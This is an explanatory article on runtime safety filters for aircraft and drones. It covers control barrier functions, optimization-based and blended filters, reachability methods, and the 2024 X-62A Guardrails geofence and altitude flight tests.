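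In November 2025, the Navy solicited an update to the jets' digital map and flight control computers, with a new software module to connect the terrain system to the controls, rather than simply copying the Air Force's software. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that work to fit the system to both types would begin.

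## Changing the command as little as possible

A switching filter has only two possible outputs, so it often changes the command more than safety requires. In the drone example, it went from full forward to full braking at 0.4 s. Coasting for one more step would have used exactly the remaining 1.2 m of margin, and the drone could still have stopped in time by then braking fully.

An optimization-based filter, which outputs the safe command closest to the desired one, can find such in-between commands. Another name for this is active set invariance filtering.

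### How fast the margin may shrink

The filter needs a test that applies to commands. Nagumo's theorem, which engineers use to check a proposed h, supplies a first version:

dh/dt ≥ 0 whenever h = 0

As Hobbs and colleagues point out, this condition is hard to use directly because the boundary has no volume. A computer that checks the state ten times a second will almost never find h at exactly zero. It will find h slightly positive, where the condition allows every command, and one step later it may find h negative.

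The control barrier function (CBF) condition applies everywhere in the safe set:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive and has units of 1/s. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate falls in proportion to h, so the margin can never fall faster than an exponential decay at rate α. At h = 0, the condition becomes Nagumo's. With α = 1 per second, a 10 m margin is at least about 3.7 m after one second and 1.4 m after two, and it never reaches zero. Designers can replace αh with any function that increases with h and equals zero at h = 0.

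A function h is a control barrier function only if, for every state in the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the condition. Otherwise the aircraft may reach a state where the filter has no safe command to output.

The drone's stopping margin passes this test. The margin is h = d − v²/(2a), with a = 5 m/s². The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed v changes at the rate u, the commanded acceleration toward the wall. The margin therefore changes at the rate −v(1 + u/5), and the condition becomes

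u ≤ −5 + 5αh/v

This sets an upper limit on forward acceleration. The limit is never below −5 while h is zero or more, so full braking is always allowed. There is no limit when the drone is hovering or backing away.

The barrier condition is also a single linear inequality for any aircraft whose dynamics are linear in the command u. Engineers call these dynamics control-affine and write them as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state x changes without a command and g describes what each command adds. The rate dh/dt is then linear in u, which makes the barrier condition linear too. If the command has two components, the allowed commands lie on one side of a straight line in the plane of possible commands.

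### The nearest allowed command

The filter then solves a small optimization problem at every control step:

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

This is a quadratic program, meaning the quantity to minimize is quadratic and the limits are linear. Standard solvers handle such programs quickly and find a solution whenever one exists.

With a single barrier and no limits on the command, the filter doesn't need a solver. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) gives the closed form. Let s be the value of dh/dt + αh under the desired command, and let b be the gradient of h multiplied by g(x), so that b measures how strongly each part of the command affects dh/dt.

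- If s ≥ 0, the desired command meets the condition, and u_act = u_des.
- If s < 0, then u_act = u_des − s·b/‖b‖².

Suppose the drone is 20 m from the wall and approaching at 10 m/s, with a margin h of 10 m, and the pilot is holding the stick full forward (u_des = +5). The margin is shrinking at 20 m/s, but with α = 1 the permitted rate is 10 m/s, so s = −10. Since b = −v/a = −2, the correction is −5. The filter therefore outputs 0, and the drone coasts.

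The filter corrects the command only along b, the direction that affects the margin. If the pilot also commands 3 m/s² to the left, parallel to the wall, the filter keeps that part unchanged and cuts only the forward part. A switching filter with a full stop as its backup would discard both.

Which safe command is "closest" to the original depends on how designers measure the difference between commands. An aircraft's commands may include an acceleration and a roll rate, which have different units and typical sizes. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, therefore put a weight on each part of the command. The weights also influence how the aircraft avoids a hazard. If designers weight changes in acceleration more heavily than changes in roll rate, the filter will tend to turn the aircraft rather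 than slow it.

Hobbs and colleagues note that, of the four designs in their tutorial, only the optimization-based filter with an explicit safe set can be built without a backup controller. They still advise having one for cases where the optimization has no solution. For example, if a gust pushes the drone out of the safe set, h is negative and the condition requires the margin to grow. Full braking only holds the margin constant, so no available command satisfies the condition. The filter can only brake fully and rely on whatever buffer the designers left.

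### Early and gentle, or late and hard

Designers choose α, and the choice matters as much as the optimization. The table shows the drone at 10 m/s under three values of α. The last column assumes the pilot holds the stick full forward from 20 m until the drone has almost stopped.

| α (per second) | Output at 20 m for a full-forward command (m/s²) | Distance at which the filter starts to limit full forward (m) | Distance at which it starts to limit steady flight (m) | Hardest braking later (m/s²) |
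|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 50 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 2 | +5 (unchanged) | 20 | 15 | 4.7 |

A small α makes the filter brake early and gently, while a large α leaves the pilot's command unchanged for longer but then requires braking almost as hard as the switching filter's. In all three cases the drone slows smoothly and creeps toward the wall, without the bursts of thrust that the unlatched switching filter produced.

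Each filter in the table makes the smallest change that satisfies its own condition, but the filters interfere by very different amounts over a whole flight. If a careful pilot flies at a steady 10 m/s and brakes fully 15 m from the wall, the drone stops with 5 m to spare and needs no intervention. With α = 2, the filter never changes this pilot's command. With α = 1 it starts slowing the drone 20 m from the wall, and with α = 0.5 it starts at 30 m. By the standard Auto GCAS designers use, both of these interventions would be nuisance activations.

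For software that updates at fixed intervals, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, requires the margin to lose no more than a set fraction of its value in each step. If the filter may use the whole margin in one step, the condition only requires the next state to be safe. A region-based switching filter applies the same test, but it responds to a failed test with the full backup, while the optimization-based filter chooses the nearest safe command. For the drone at 0.4 s, that command is to coast. One step later the margin is zero and the filter has to brake fully, so coasting delays full braking by a tenth of a second.

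Even with a well-chosen α, the filter doesn't plan ahead. Molnar and colleagues note that most CBF-based controllers respond only to the current state, which makes them easy to compute but can make them perform worse than methods that preview the future path. Suppose the drone is heading slightly to one side of a pillar. A small turn 50 m away would take it past at full speed, but the filter doesn't change the command then because the command is still allowed. It has to make a much larger change later.

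### Limits that the command reaches only through acceleration

The stopping margin works as a barrier because it depends on the drone's speed, which the command changes directly. Engineers often start with a simpler limit, such as keeping the distance d above zero. That distance shrinks at the rate v regardless of the current command, so the barrier condition becomes v ≤ αd. The command u doesn't appear in this condition, so the filter can't make it hold at that moment by changing u.

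The usual remedy is a higher-order barrier. Designers treat the condition itself as a new margin, h_e = dh/dt + αh, and apply the barrier condition to that. For the drone, h_e = αd − v, and its rate of change does depend on u. Using the same α both times gives

u ≤ α²d − 2αv

Molnar and colleagues state that the filter is guaranteed to keep the aircraft in the set of states where both the original margin and the new one are zero or more. This set is smaller than the original, sometimes much smaller. With α = 0.5, the drone's speed in m/s may be at most half its distance from the wall in meters. At 5 m from the wall, it may fly at most 2.5 m/s, although it could stop safely from 7.1 m/s. At 20 m and 10 m/s, the filter already brakes fully, even though the drone needs only 10 m to stop.

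Raising α permits higher speeds but can invalidate the guarantee. With α = 1, the drone may fly at 12 m/s when it is 12 m from the wall. It needs 14.4 m to stop from that speed, so it will hit the wall at about 4.9 m/s even under full braking. The formula for h_e doesn't account for how hard the drone can brake, so it can classify a state as safe when a collision is already unavoidable.

The construction is harder for fixed-wing aircraft because they must roll before they can turn, so some commands affect the flight path less directly than others.

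### When no command is allowed

In the 12 m example, the higher-order condition requires u ≤ −12, but the drone can only deliver −5, so the quadratic program has no solution. Software can hide the problem by clipping the command to what the actuators can deliver, or by relaxing the safety condition until a solution exists. Molnar and colleagues warn that both methods lose the formal guarantee. Their own filter places no limits on the command, and they tuned it so the commands stayed reasonable in simulation.

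The sound remedy is to find a function h that accounts for the actuators from the start, as the stopping margin does. This requires finding a control invariant set, which Hobbs and colleagues call the key challenge of the method. Another remedy derives the barrier from a simulated backup maneuver that the aircraft can certainly fly, but this adds computation. For a model with n state variables, van Wijk and colleagues count n + n² differential equations to integrate at every step, which is 6 for the drone and 56 for an aircraft model with seven variables. They add that certification rules may prohibit solving a large quadratic program in flight.

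A less demanding option is to let the program break a limit. Schoellig and colleagues describe *slack variables*, which measure how far the solution exceeds each limit. The program adds a penalty for any excess to the quantity it minimizes. If the penalty is large enough, a convex program (the kind that includes the drone's) gives the same answer as it would without slack variables whenever all the limits can hold. The filter then always has an output, but that output may be unsafe in the cases that matter most, when the limits cannot all hold.

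Several limits can also conflict even though the drone could satisfy each one alone. Suppose a second drone is closing in from behind while the wall lies ahead. The wall's barrier might require u ≤ −3 and the other drone's barrier u ≥ −1, and no command does both. Designers have three main ways to deal with this:

- They can rank the limits, as NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture does for switching filters.
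- They can give each limit its own slack penalty, so that the filter spreads the violation according to the weights. It may then break every limit a little.
- They can merge the limits into one barrier before the flight, as Molnar and colleagues do for collision avoidance and several geofence boundaries.

Merging has the advantage that a single barrier brings back the closed form. The smallest of several margins would be the natural choice, but it has sharp corners where one margin takes over from another, and the filter needs a smooth function. Hobbs and colleagues use a smooth approximation that always lies slightly below the smallest value:

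h = −(1/p) ln(e^(−p·h₁) + e^(−p·h₂))

A larger p brings the result closer to the true minimum. With p = 5 per meter and two equal margins, the merged margin is 0.14 m too small, so the filter acts slightly early. The bigger drawback is that designers must check the merged function again, because two valid barriers don't always combine into a valid one. No formula can help if the drone has no safe maneuver available.

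### Safe but stuck

A filter can also satisfy every condition and still prevent the aircraft from finishing its task. If a pillar stands directly between a drone and its destination, and the autopilot commands straight ahead, the filter cuts the forward command. It adds no sideways motion, because that would change the command more than slowing down would. The drone stops in front of the pillar and hovers there until its battery runs low, a situation called deadlock.

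A related problem is chatter, which *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) attributes to the fact that controllers are usually designed without considering the filter.

The natural remedy for deadlock is a planner that looks further ahead and chooses a route around the obstacle. Such a planner needs more computation and requires information that the filter may not have, such as a map or the command source's intentions.

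Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, show how much looking ahead can help. They simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a small pocket in one wall. An obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through again and again at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, so the robot had to hide in the pocket and then make a run for the goal. The backup maneuver was to drive to the pocket and stay there. They compared three filters over five trials with random starting conditions:

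| Filter | How it decides | Time that the original controller kept control | Reached the goal | Average computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | solves a quadratic program with a barrier based on the backup maneuver | 28.8% | no | 10.33 |
| Model predictive shielding | switches to the backup if it would fail after one more step | 55.3% | no | 1.31 |
| gatekeeper | searches for the longest time that the original controller can run before a safe switch | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 |

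All three methods kept the robot safe. The backup CBF and model predictive shielding sent the robot back toward the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so the robot never got through. Gatekeeper let the obstacle pass once and then released the robot, because it had found a later time when the robot could still switch to the backup. Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel cut its average computing time to 1.30 ms.

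The backup CBF interfered the most even though it was the only one of the three filters that searched for the nearest command, so optimization alone does not make a filter less intrusive. But five trials in one hallway don't establish a general ranking. In a second scenario, a simulated highway, all three filters reached the goal, although gatekeeper was again the only one that never interfered unnecessarily. Gatekeeper has to simulate the original controller for up to 10 s, which is possible for an autopilot but not for a human pilot.

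### Planning a path or mapping every state

Two other families of filter take more of the future into account. At every step, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a sequence of commands that begins as close as possible to the desired command, breaks no limit over a fixed horizon and ends in a small set of states known to be safe. It outputs only the first command, since it plans a new sequence at the next step. It resembles the simulation-based switching filter, but it searches for a recovery instead of testing one fixed maneuver, so it can approve states from which that maneuver would fail.

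A *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* filter does most of its computation before the flight. Software divides the state space into a grid, starts from the states that already break a limit, and works backward to find every state from which the worst possible disturbance would make a violation unavoidable. The remaining states form the viability kernel, the largest safe set, apart from small errors due to the grid. In flight, the computer only looks up the precomputed value for the current state.

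Schoellig and colleagues compare these methods with barriers. Their main points are as follows:

| Filter | Work before the flight | Work at each step | Safe set | With more state variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | find a valid h | solve a small program that covers one step | usually smaller than the largest | h becomes harder to find |
| Predictive | find a small final safe set | plan a path over the whole horizon | depends on the horizon and the final set | planning becomes slower, and is hardest for nonlinear aircraft |
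| Hamilton–Jacobi | compute values over a grid | look up a value | the largest, up to grid error | time and memory grow exponentially |

Designers can also combine the methods by using a Hamilton–Jacobi value as the barrier h. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a weakness of the basic reachability controller. The controller never allows the safety value to fall, so designers usually activate it only near the boundary. A barrier condition addresses this by letting the value fall gradually.

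The exponential growth limits the use of reachability for aircraft. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit for grids at about five or six state variables and says that even small problems take seconds to minutes. Graphics processors have cut these times. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) recompute the set on a workstation 112 times a second for a three-variable pursuit problem and 61 times a second for a four-variable one. The filter can then update its set during the flight to account for a new wind or obstacle.

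Their four-variable grid has 31 points per variable, or about a million cells. The aircraft model that Molnar and colleagues use has seven variables, so a grid at the same resolution would need 27.5 billion cells. Storing just one number per cell would take about 110 gigabytes.

Neural networks can replace the grid. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 variables, and their learned filter also prevented collisions on a physical model car. But a network only approximates the true values, and an error can mark an unsafe state as safe. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that such approximations lack formal guarantees, though they have performed well in experiments. *ConDR* (2026) therefore trains its network to overestimate the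 unsafe region, which excludes some safe states but reduces dangerous errors.

### Four filters on one docking task

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tested switching and optimization-based filters on the same problem, each with an explicit and an implicit safe set. In the simulation, a 12 kg spacecraft started 9.85 km from its target. It had to stay below 10 m/s along each axis and slow down as it approached, to no more than 0.2 m/s at docking. The primary controller was deliberately aggressive and ignored both limits. The filters ran once a second, and the implicit ones simulated 5 s of the backup maneuver.

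All four kept the spacecraft within its limits. The average computing times, over 100 simulations and relative to the fastest filter, were:

| Filter | Relative computing time |
|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1.00 |
| Explicit optimization | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimization | 13.33 |

Simulating the backup maneuver took much longer than solving the quadratic program. Optimization more than tripled the explicit filter's computation time but increased the implicit filter's by only 18%.

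The explicit switching filter held the spacecraft exactly at the speed limit, while the implicit one switched rapidly back and forth between the primary controller and the backup near the limit. Both optimization-based filters began to act earlier and kept the spacecraft from ever reaching the limit.

Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit filters wherever someone can define the safe set, switching filters for slow processors, and optimization for physical tests and operations if the computer is fast enough. But the docking task favored the explicit filters, because the thrusters were strong enough that the safe set was the same as the constraint set and nobody had to search for it. The comparison also measured computing time but not how much each filter changed the commands, which is where optimization is claimed to have its main advantage.

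## Blending the pilot's command with a backup maneuver, and the F-16 flight tests

A blended filter gives the backup maneuver a growing share of control as the aircraft approaches a limit. The pilot feels a gradual push instead of losing control all at once, and the filter needs less computation than an optimization-based one. In September 2024, a pilot flew a modified F-16 with a blended filter and tried to break the limits it enforced.

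### A margin from a simulated recovery

A blended filter uses the same simulated recovery as the implicit switching filter. Its margin h is either the lowest value of the safety function along the simulated path or the value of the backup set's function at the end of that path, whichever is smaller.

A switching filter only checks whether h is negative. A blended filter also uses the size of h, so the two values used to compute it need comparable scales. Suppose the backup set contains all states with speeds below 0.1 m/s, and its function is 0.1 minus the speed. That function never exceeds 0.1, so neither does h, even a kilometer from the wall. The filter would still classify every state correctly, but it could not distinguish a distant wall from a near one.

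A longer horizon enlarges the safe set, but each simulation then requires more computation. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, Uzun and Daş (2026) keep the horizon short by storing the results of earlier simulations. When a simulated recovery succeeds, the computer covers its path with small regions from which the backup controller is certain to reach the backup set. Later simulations only have to reach one of these regions. In the paper's test, a simulated quadrotor completed its task safely with a shorter horizon than the standard method needed. A new obstacle could make some stored regions unsafe, so the computer would have to check them again.

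### Why the nearest safe command is expensive to find

Wherever h is zero or more, the backup controller can supply a safe command. The actuators can deliver it because the simulation uses only commands within their limits. The higher-order barrier did not guarantee a safe command within those limits, so it could allow a state from which even full braking would not prevent a collision.

An optimization-based filter can use the simulated margin as its barrier, called a backup control barrier function (backup CBF). The filter then uses the backup maneuver only to define the safe set.

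To apply the barrier condition, dh/dt ≥ −αh, the computer must calculate how each possible command would change h. That takes one line of algebra for the drone's formula, but it is harder for a simulated margin, which depends on a whole future path. The computer must calculate how a small change in each state variable now would shift every variable at each later moment. These calculations account for most of the equations the filter has to solve, which total 72 for an aircraft model with eight variables and 182 for a quadrotor model with 13. The filter also has to apply the condition at many points along the path.

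Singletary, Swann and colleagues say in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) that running this kind of filter in real time typically takes a desktop-grade processor, which a small racing drone can't carry.

### Sharing control according to the margin

The blended filter avoids the gradient and the optimization. It outputs a weighted average of the pilot's command u_des and the backup controller's command u_b:

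u_act = (1 − λ)·u_des + λ·u_b, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

The weight λ is the backup's share of control. It is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin is gone. The constant β sets how late λ starts to grow. The 2022 drone paper instead defines λ as the pilot's share.

Suppose the drone's pilot holds the stick full forward (+5 m/s²), the backup is full braking (−5 m/s²), and β is 0.3 per meter. At a 10 m margin, λ is about 0.05 and the output is 4.5 m/s². At 1 m, λ is 0.74 and the output is −2.4 m/s², so the drone is braking about half as hard as it can.

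The next table shows the effect of β. The last two columns apply when the pilot holds the stick full forward, starting 20 m away at 10 m/s, and the filter updates continuously.

| β (per meter) | Output at a 10 m margin (m/s²) | Output at a 1 m margin (m/s²) | Distance at which the drone starts to slow (m) | Top speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.3 | −4.0 | 17.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.3 | +4.5 | −2.4 | 15.1 | 11.3 |
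| 1 | +5.0 | +1.3 | 15.0 | 12.0 |

With β = 1, the filter behaves almost like a switching filter. With β = 0.1, it removes most of the pilot's commanded acceleration while the drone still has a 10 m margin.

The exponential never quite reaches zero, so the filter slightly alters even safe commands. For example, if the pilot asks for a steady 10 m/s at a 10 m margin, the filter with β = 0.3 brakes at 0.25 m/s². Far from any limit, the change is too small to notice. Designers could instead choose a function that is exactly zero above some margin, because the safety proof only requires λ to vary smoothly enough and to equal 1 when h is zero.

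### Why the aircraft cannot cross the edge

The margin changes continuously as the aircraft moves, so the aircraft can't leave the safe set without passing through h = 0. At that point λ is 1 and the filter outputs exactly the backup command. The safe set is forward invariant under the backup controller, so the aircraft stays inside.

Like Nagumo's condition, this argument applies only at the boundary, and a computer that checks the aircraft's state at intervals will almost never do so exactly there. Blending helps because the output is already close to the backup command when the aircraft is near the boundary, but the filter still needs to update quickly. With β = 1 and a margin of 0.3 m, the drone at 12 m/s would lose about 0.6 m of margin in a tenth of a second, so a filter updating ten times a second could let it cross the boundary.

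The output also respects the control limits, because if the aircraft can deliver each of two commands, it can normally deliver any weighted average of them. This requires the set of available commands to be convex, as it is when each command has its own upper and lower limit.

The filter doesn't use the gradient of h, so the margin can have sharp corners. Designers can therefore combine several limits by taking the smallest of their margins. The optimization-based filter needed a smooth approximation of this minimum.

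### Stuck at the wall, or swinging in front of it

The weighted average gives the pilot's command the same weight in every direction. If the pilot also commands 3 m/s² to the left, parallel to the wall, the optimization-based filter leaves that part unchanged, but the blended filter with β = 0.3 cuts it to 0.8 m/s² at a 1 m margin. The 2022 drone paper acknowledges this weakness, which matters little for geofencing but would matter for racing drones that have to move quickly past each other.

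The backup maneuver also has to do more than stop the drone, which could otherwise get stuck near the wall. In the example with β = 0.3, the drone comes to rest less than a millimeter from the wall. If the backup then commands a hover, λ is almost exactly 1, so even when the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the filter passes on only about 0.01% of that command.

The solution for the racing drone was a backup controller that moves the drone away from a nearby boundary. Within a set distance of the boundary, the controller commands the drone to move away at a speed that increases as the drone gets closer. The drone comes to rest where the pilot's command and the backup's command balance, and the pilot keeps some control.

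A backup that pushes away too bluntly causes a different problem by making the drone oscillate. If the backup always commands full reverse thrust while the pilot keeps the stick full forward, the two commands cancel 2.3 m from the wall, but the drone doesn't settle there. It first stops almost at the wall, then swings out to 5.3 m, back to 0.8 m and out again to 4.1 m. The filter acts like a spring with very little damping, because it pushes harder as the drone gets closer but does little to slow it on the way out.

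van Wijk and colleagues found the same behavior in simulation. Their blended filter kept a fixed-wing aircraft inside a geofence at 200 m/s, but λ switched back and forth between 0 and 1, and the aircraft rolled from side to side as it flew along the boundary.

The 2022 drone paper reported the opposite result for a simulated pendulum. When both filters were tuned to approach the boundary quickly, the backup CBF oscillated and the blended filter did not. The pendulum's backup controller responded to speed as well as position, which damps the motion. Oscillation therefore seems to depend on the backup controller and the tuning at least as much as on whether the filter blends or optimizes.

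### Choosing the smallest share that is safe

Designers of a blended filter tune β by hand. In 2025, van Wijk and colleagues proposed a filter that also outputs a weighted average of the two commands, but calculates λ at every step. It does this by searching for the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier condition at every point along the simulated recovery.

The optimization now has one unknown, λ, so a formula gives the solution. For each point on the path, let a be the amount by which the pilot's command satisfies the condition (negative if it fails), and let b be the improvement from switching entirely to the backup command. The condition at that point is a + bλ ≥ 0. Where b is positive, λ must be at least −a/b. The filter uses the largest of these values, or zero if none is positive.

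For the drone at 20 m and 10 m/s, with α = 1 per second and the stick full forward, this gives λ = 0.5. The drone coasts, as it did with the optimization-based filter. The two methods give the same result because the drone has a single command, and the pilot's and backup's values for it are at opposite ends of its range. An aircraft with several commands has safe options that don't lie between the pilot's command and the backup's, and blending can't produce them.

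The method still needs to know how the simulated path would shift, but only for two commands, the pilot's and the backup's. This reduces the number of equations:

| Filter | How it sets the command | Equations for an eight-variable aircraft | Equations for a 13-variable quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | finds the nearest safe command | 72 | 182 |
| Optimal interpolation | finds the smallest safe share for the backup | 24 | 39 |
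| Blended | applies a preset function of the margin | 8 | 13 |

In the same geofence simulation, the aircraft flew smoothly along the boundary with the new filter. Van Wijk and colleagues left tests on onboard hardware to future work, so only the fully blended design has flight-test results.

### Racing drones at a geofence

In the 2022 tests, a human pilot wearing video goggles flew a racing drone with a 7-inch frame. The filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller and updated 400 times a second, with each calculation taking about 350 microseconds. It adjusted the pilot's throttle and rotation commands before they reached the ordinary flight controller, so the designers didn't have to model each motor.

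For racing speeds, the designers had to change how the filter measured its margin. For a drone to brake smoothly from 100 km/h, the backup's share of the command has to start growing far from the boundary, but the same setting would hold back a slow drone that had plenty of room. The designers therefore divided the margin by the drone's speed toward the boundary, which gives the margin in seconds rather than meters.

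In the fastest test, the pilot flew toward a boundary 40 m from the starting point and reached 104 km/h. The drone began to brake 15 m from the boundary, tilting almost 90°, and stopped 1.7 m short while the pilot was still trying to fly through it. Stopping in that distance takes an average deceleration of about 3.2 g. The pilot could then fly away from the boundary normally.

In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at 70 m to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h and stopped 1.8 m above the ground. Without drag, a free fall from that height would end at over 130 km/h. In the designers' simulation, which also left out drag, the drone still reached only 70 km/h, so the filter must have been adding thrust for much of the way down. The drawback of intervening gradually is that the filter has to start early.

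Four more flights tested the filter's consistency. The drone headed toward a boundary two to four times in each flight but never crossed one, and the pilot always kept some control. The boundaries formed a simple box in open air, and GPS measured the drone's position. The tests didn't include moving obstacles or obstacles the drone had to detect for itself.

*Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) extended the method to groups of drones. Its backup maneuver changes over time, which enlarges the safe set and prevents the drones from blocking one another indefinitely.

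### Guardrails on the X-62A

The F-16 tests used a blended filter called Guardrails. Singletary and colleagues worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to complete 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between September 9 and 20, 2024. They published the results in March 2026 and believe the tests were the first use of a barrier-function method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

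The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight software. It has protections that don't depend on the software under test. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits, and Edwards Air Force Base says that safety pilots on board can independently disengage AI software. The altitude floor in the tests was thousands of feet above the ground, so a failure of Guardrails would not have caused an immediate crash.

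The X-62A can fly under an AI pilot, but a human flew all of these tests, so they provide no direct evidence about how the filter works with a learned policy. The proof covers any command source that gives allowed commands and responds smoothly enough to the aircraft's state.

Guardrails controlled the load factor and the roll rate. It converted the pilot's pitch command into a load factor, blended the pilot's load factor and roll rate commands with the backup controller's, and passed the result to the jet's existing control system.

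To simulate the backup maneuver, the filter used a model with eight variables: the roll, pitch and yaw angles, the north and east position, the altitude, the roll rate and the load factor. The model treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. It also assumes that the jet's nose points exactly where the jet is going. The roll rate and load factor don't respond instantly but approach the commanded values through a simple lag:

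dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

Here N is the actual load factor, u is the commanded one, and τ is a time constant. In the model, N moves smoothly toward u and never overshoots it.

The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. It suits both a geofence and altitude limits, because the jet turns away from the boundary without climbing or descending. The backup set contained the states in which the turn was complete. A jet flying directly away from a single straight boundary can continue safely, but if another boundary lay ahead after the turn, it would need a different backup set, such as a circular flight path.

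A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ and has a radius of V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed. At 200 m/s, a 60° bank gives 2 g and a radius of 2.4 km, while a 75° bank gives 3.9 g and a radius of 1.1 km. A steeper backup turn therefore lets the jet fly closer to the geofence before the filter has to act, but puts more load on the pilot.

Singletary and colleagues left the exact backup controller out of their paper. They say they tuned it using simulations and pilots' comments on how it felt.

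### Pulling too hard, too high and too low

The first test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g. Guardrails capped the command at 4 g instead of blending it with a backup maneuver. In the model, capping the command is enough to enforce the limit because the load factor never overshoots.

The real jet's measured load factor exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, because its actuators are more complicated than the simple lag in the model. The same overshoots appeared in the later combined tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest capping the command slightly below the limit, or using a better actuator model and treating the load factor as part of the state. Neither change seems difficult. The load stayed well below what the pilot had asked for, but their statement that the filter satisfied its limits in all tests is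 not quite accurate.

The altitude test set a floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft. The jet started just under 21,000 ft. The pilot first tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor. The filter had to keep the jet between these limits, change the load factor gently, allow free movement away from a limit and always leave the pilot some control.

The jet stayed between the limits. The backup's share of the command remained below 1 throughout and quickly fell to zero when the pilot pitched down from the ceiling. Guardrails could also hold the jet near a limit for a long time while the pilot kept pushing toward it, whereas Auto GCAS flies one recovery and hands back control.

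When the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the jet bounced gently near them, much like the drone in front of the wall. This happened because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup maneuver, which pushed the other way. Singletary and colleagues say that a stronger backup maneuver, or a blending function that took more control from the pilot near the limit, could reduce the bouncing, but they chose to keep the pilot's share of control.

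### Attacking the geofence

In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails measured the margin as a time to collision, based on the jet's velocity and its distance from the boundary. About 25 seconds into the run, Guardrails' commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and it banked the jet until the jet was flying parallel to the boundary. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot tried to roll aggressively toward the restricted side, but the jet barely rolled.

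During this attack on the geofence, the backup's share was close to 1, so the pilot had almost no control over the roll. The filter held the boundary, but it behaved almost like a switching filter. In the altitude test, it had held the limit while leaving the pilot a meaningful share of control.

The next test combined the geofence with the altitude floor. The pilot approached with the nose about five degrees down so the jet would reach both limits at about the same time. The filter banked the jet to about 60° and commanded between 1 and 3 g, turning away from the boundary while pulling the nose up. The run ended when the pilot took over.

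The last tests enforced the geofence, the altitude limits and the load factor limits together. In one run, the filter gradually banked the jet to 75° to turn it parallel to the boundary. The pilot tried for about 30 seconds to bank toward the boundary and failed, then flew away from it and got control back. The pilot then rolled 75° the other way and turned hard toward the boundary again, with the nose dropping toward the altitude floor. The filter stopped this attempt too. As the jet reached the floor, the pilot pulled up hard, and the filter allowed this but limited the command to 4 g.

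In the longest run, the pilot tried to push the jet past the limits several times over ten minutes. The filter sometimes had to roll the jet opposite to the pilot's command. The jet never crossed the geofence or the floor, but the load factor again slightly exceeded its limit.

### Early activation and lost speed

Guardrails began to act relatively far above the altitude floor, when the pilot still had room to maneuver. Part of the cause may be the blending function, which always starts to intervene before the margin is gone. Singletary and colleagues suggest tuning this function or improving the backup maneuver. But stronger blending, which would reduce the bouncing, would also take more control from the pilot.

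A filter whose margin is based on a backup maneuver can activate too early even when it is perfectly tuned. Kim and colleagues explain that such a filter checks whether the backup would be safe, not whether the pilot's own path is. In their highway simulation, the car's lane was clear, but its backup maneuver was to move past another car into a lane farther over. Two of the three filters started that lane change unnecessarily because the backup was about to become unsafe. An aircraft flying safely along a valley would have a similar problem if its only backup were a 180-degree turn that didn't fit between the hillsides. A second backup, such as a climb, would help.

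The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests, which the model doesn't predict because it leaves out changes in airspeed. A steep level turn creates a lot of drag, and a slower wing can produce less lift, so the jet might eventually be unable to hold the load factor that its simulated recovery assumes. Singletary and colleagues propose limits on pitch and angle of attack to help prevent this.

Guardrails has far less flight experience than Auto GCAS had before it entered service. If its 14 test points were independent samples of the same kind of attack, a record without failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19% at 95% confidence, compared with up to about 0.2% for Auto GCAS. The 14 points were not a random sample, but they included deliberate attacks, which are harder than ordinary flying, so the result is more informative than the small number suggests.

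The people who reported the tests also have a commercial interest in the result. The lead author, Andrew Singletary, is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which sells safety filters for robots. SiliconANGLE (2024) describes its product, Supervisor, as offering collision avoidance and geofencing. Cove Fund's *3Laws*, an investor's page, names the senior author, Aaron Ames, as another founder. The paper does report its own overshoots and oscillations, and Ames was also on van Wijk's team, which criticized blending. But the paper omits the exact backup controller, which makes the work harder for an outside group to repeat.

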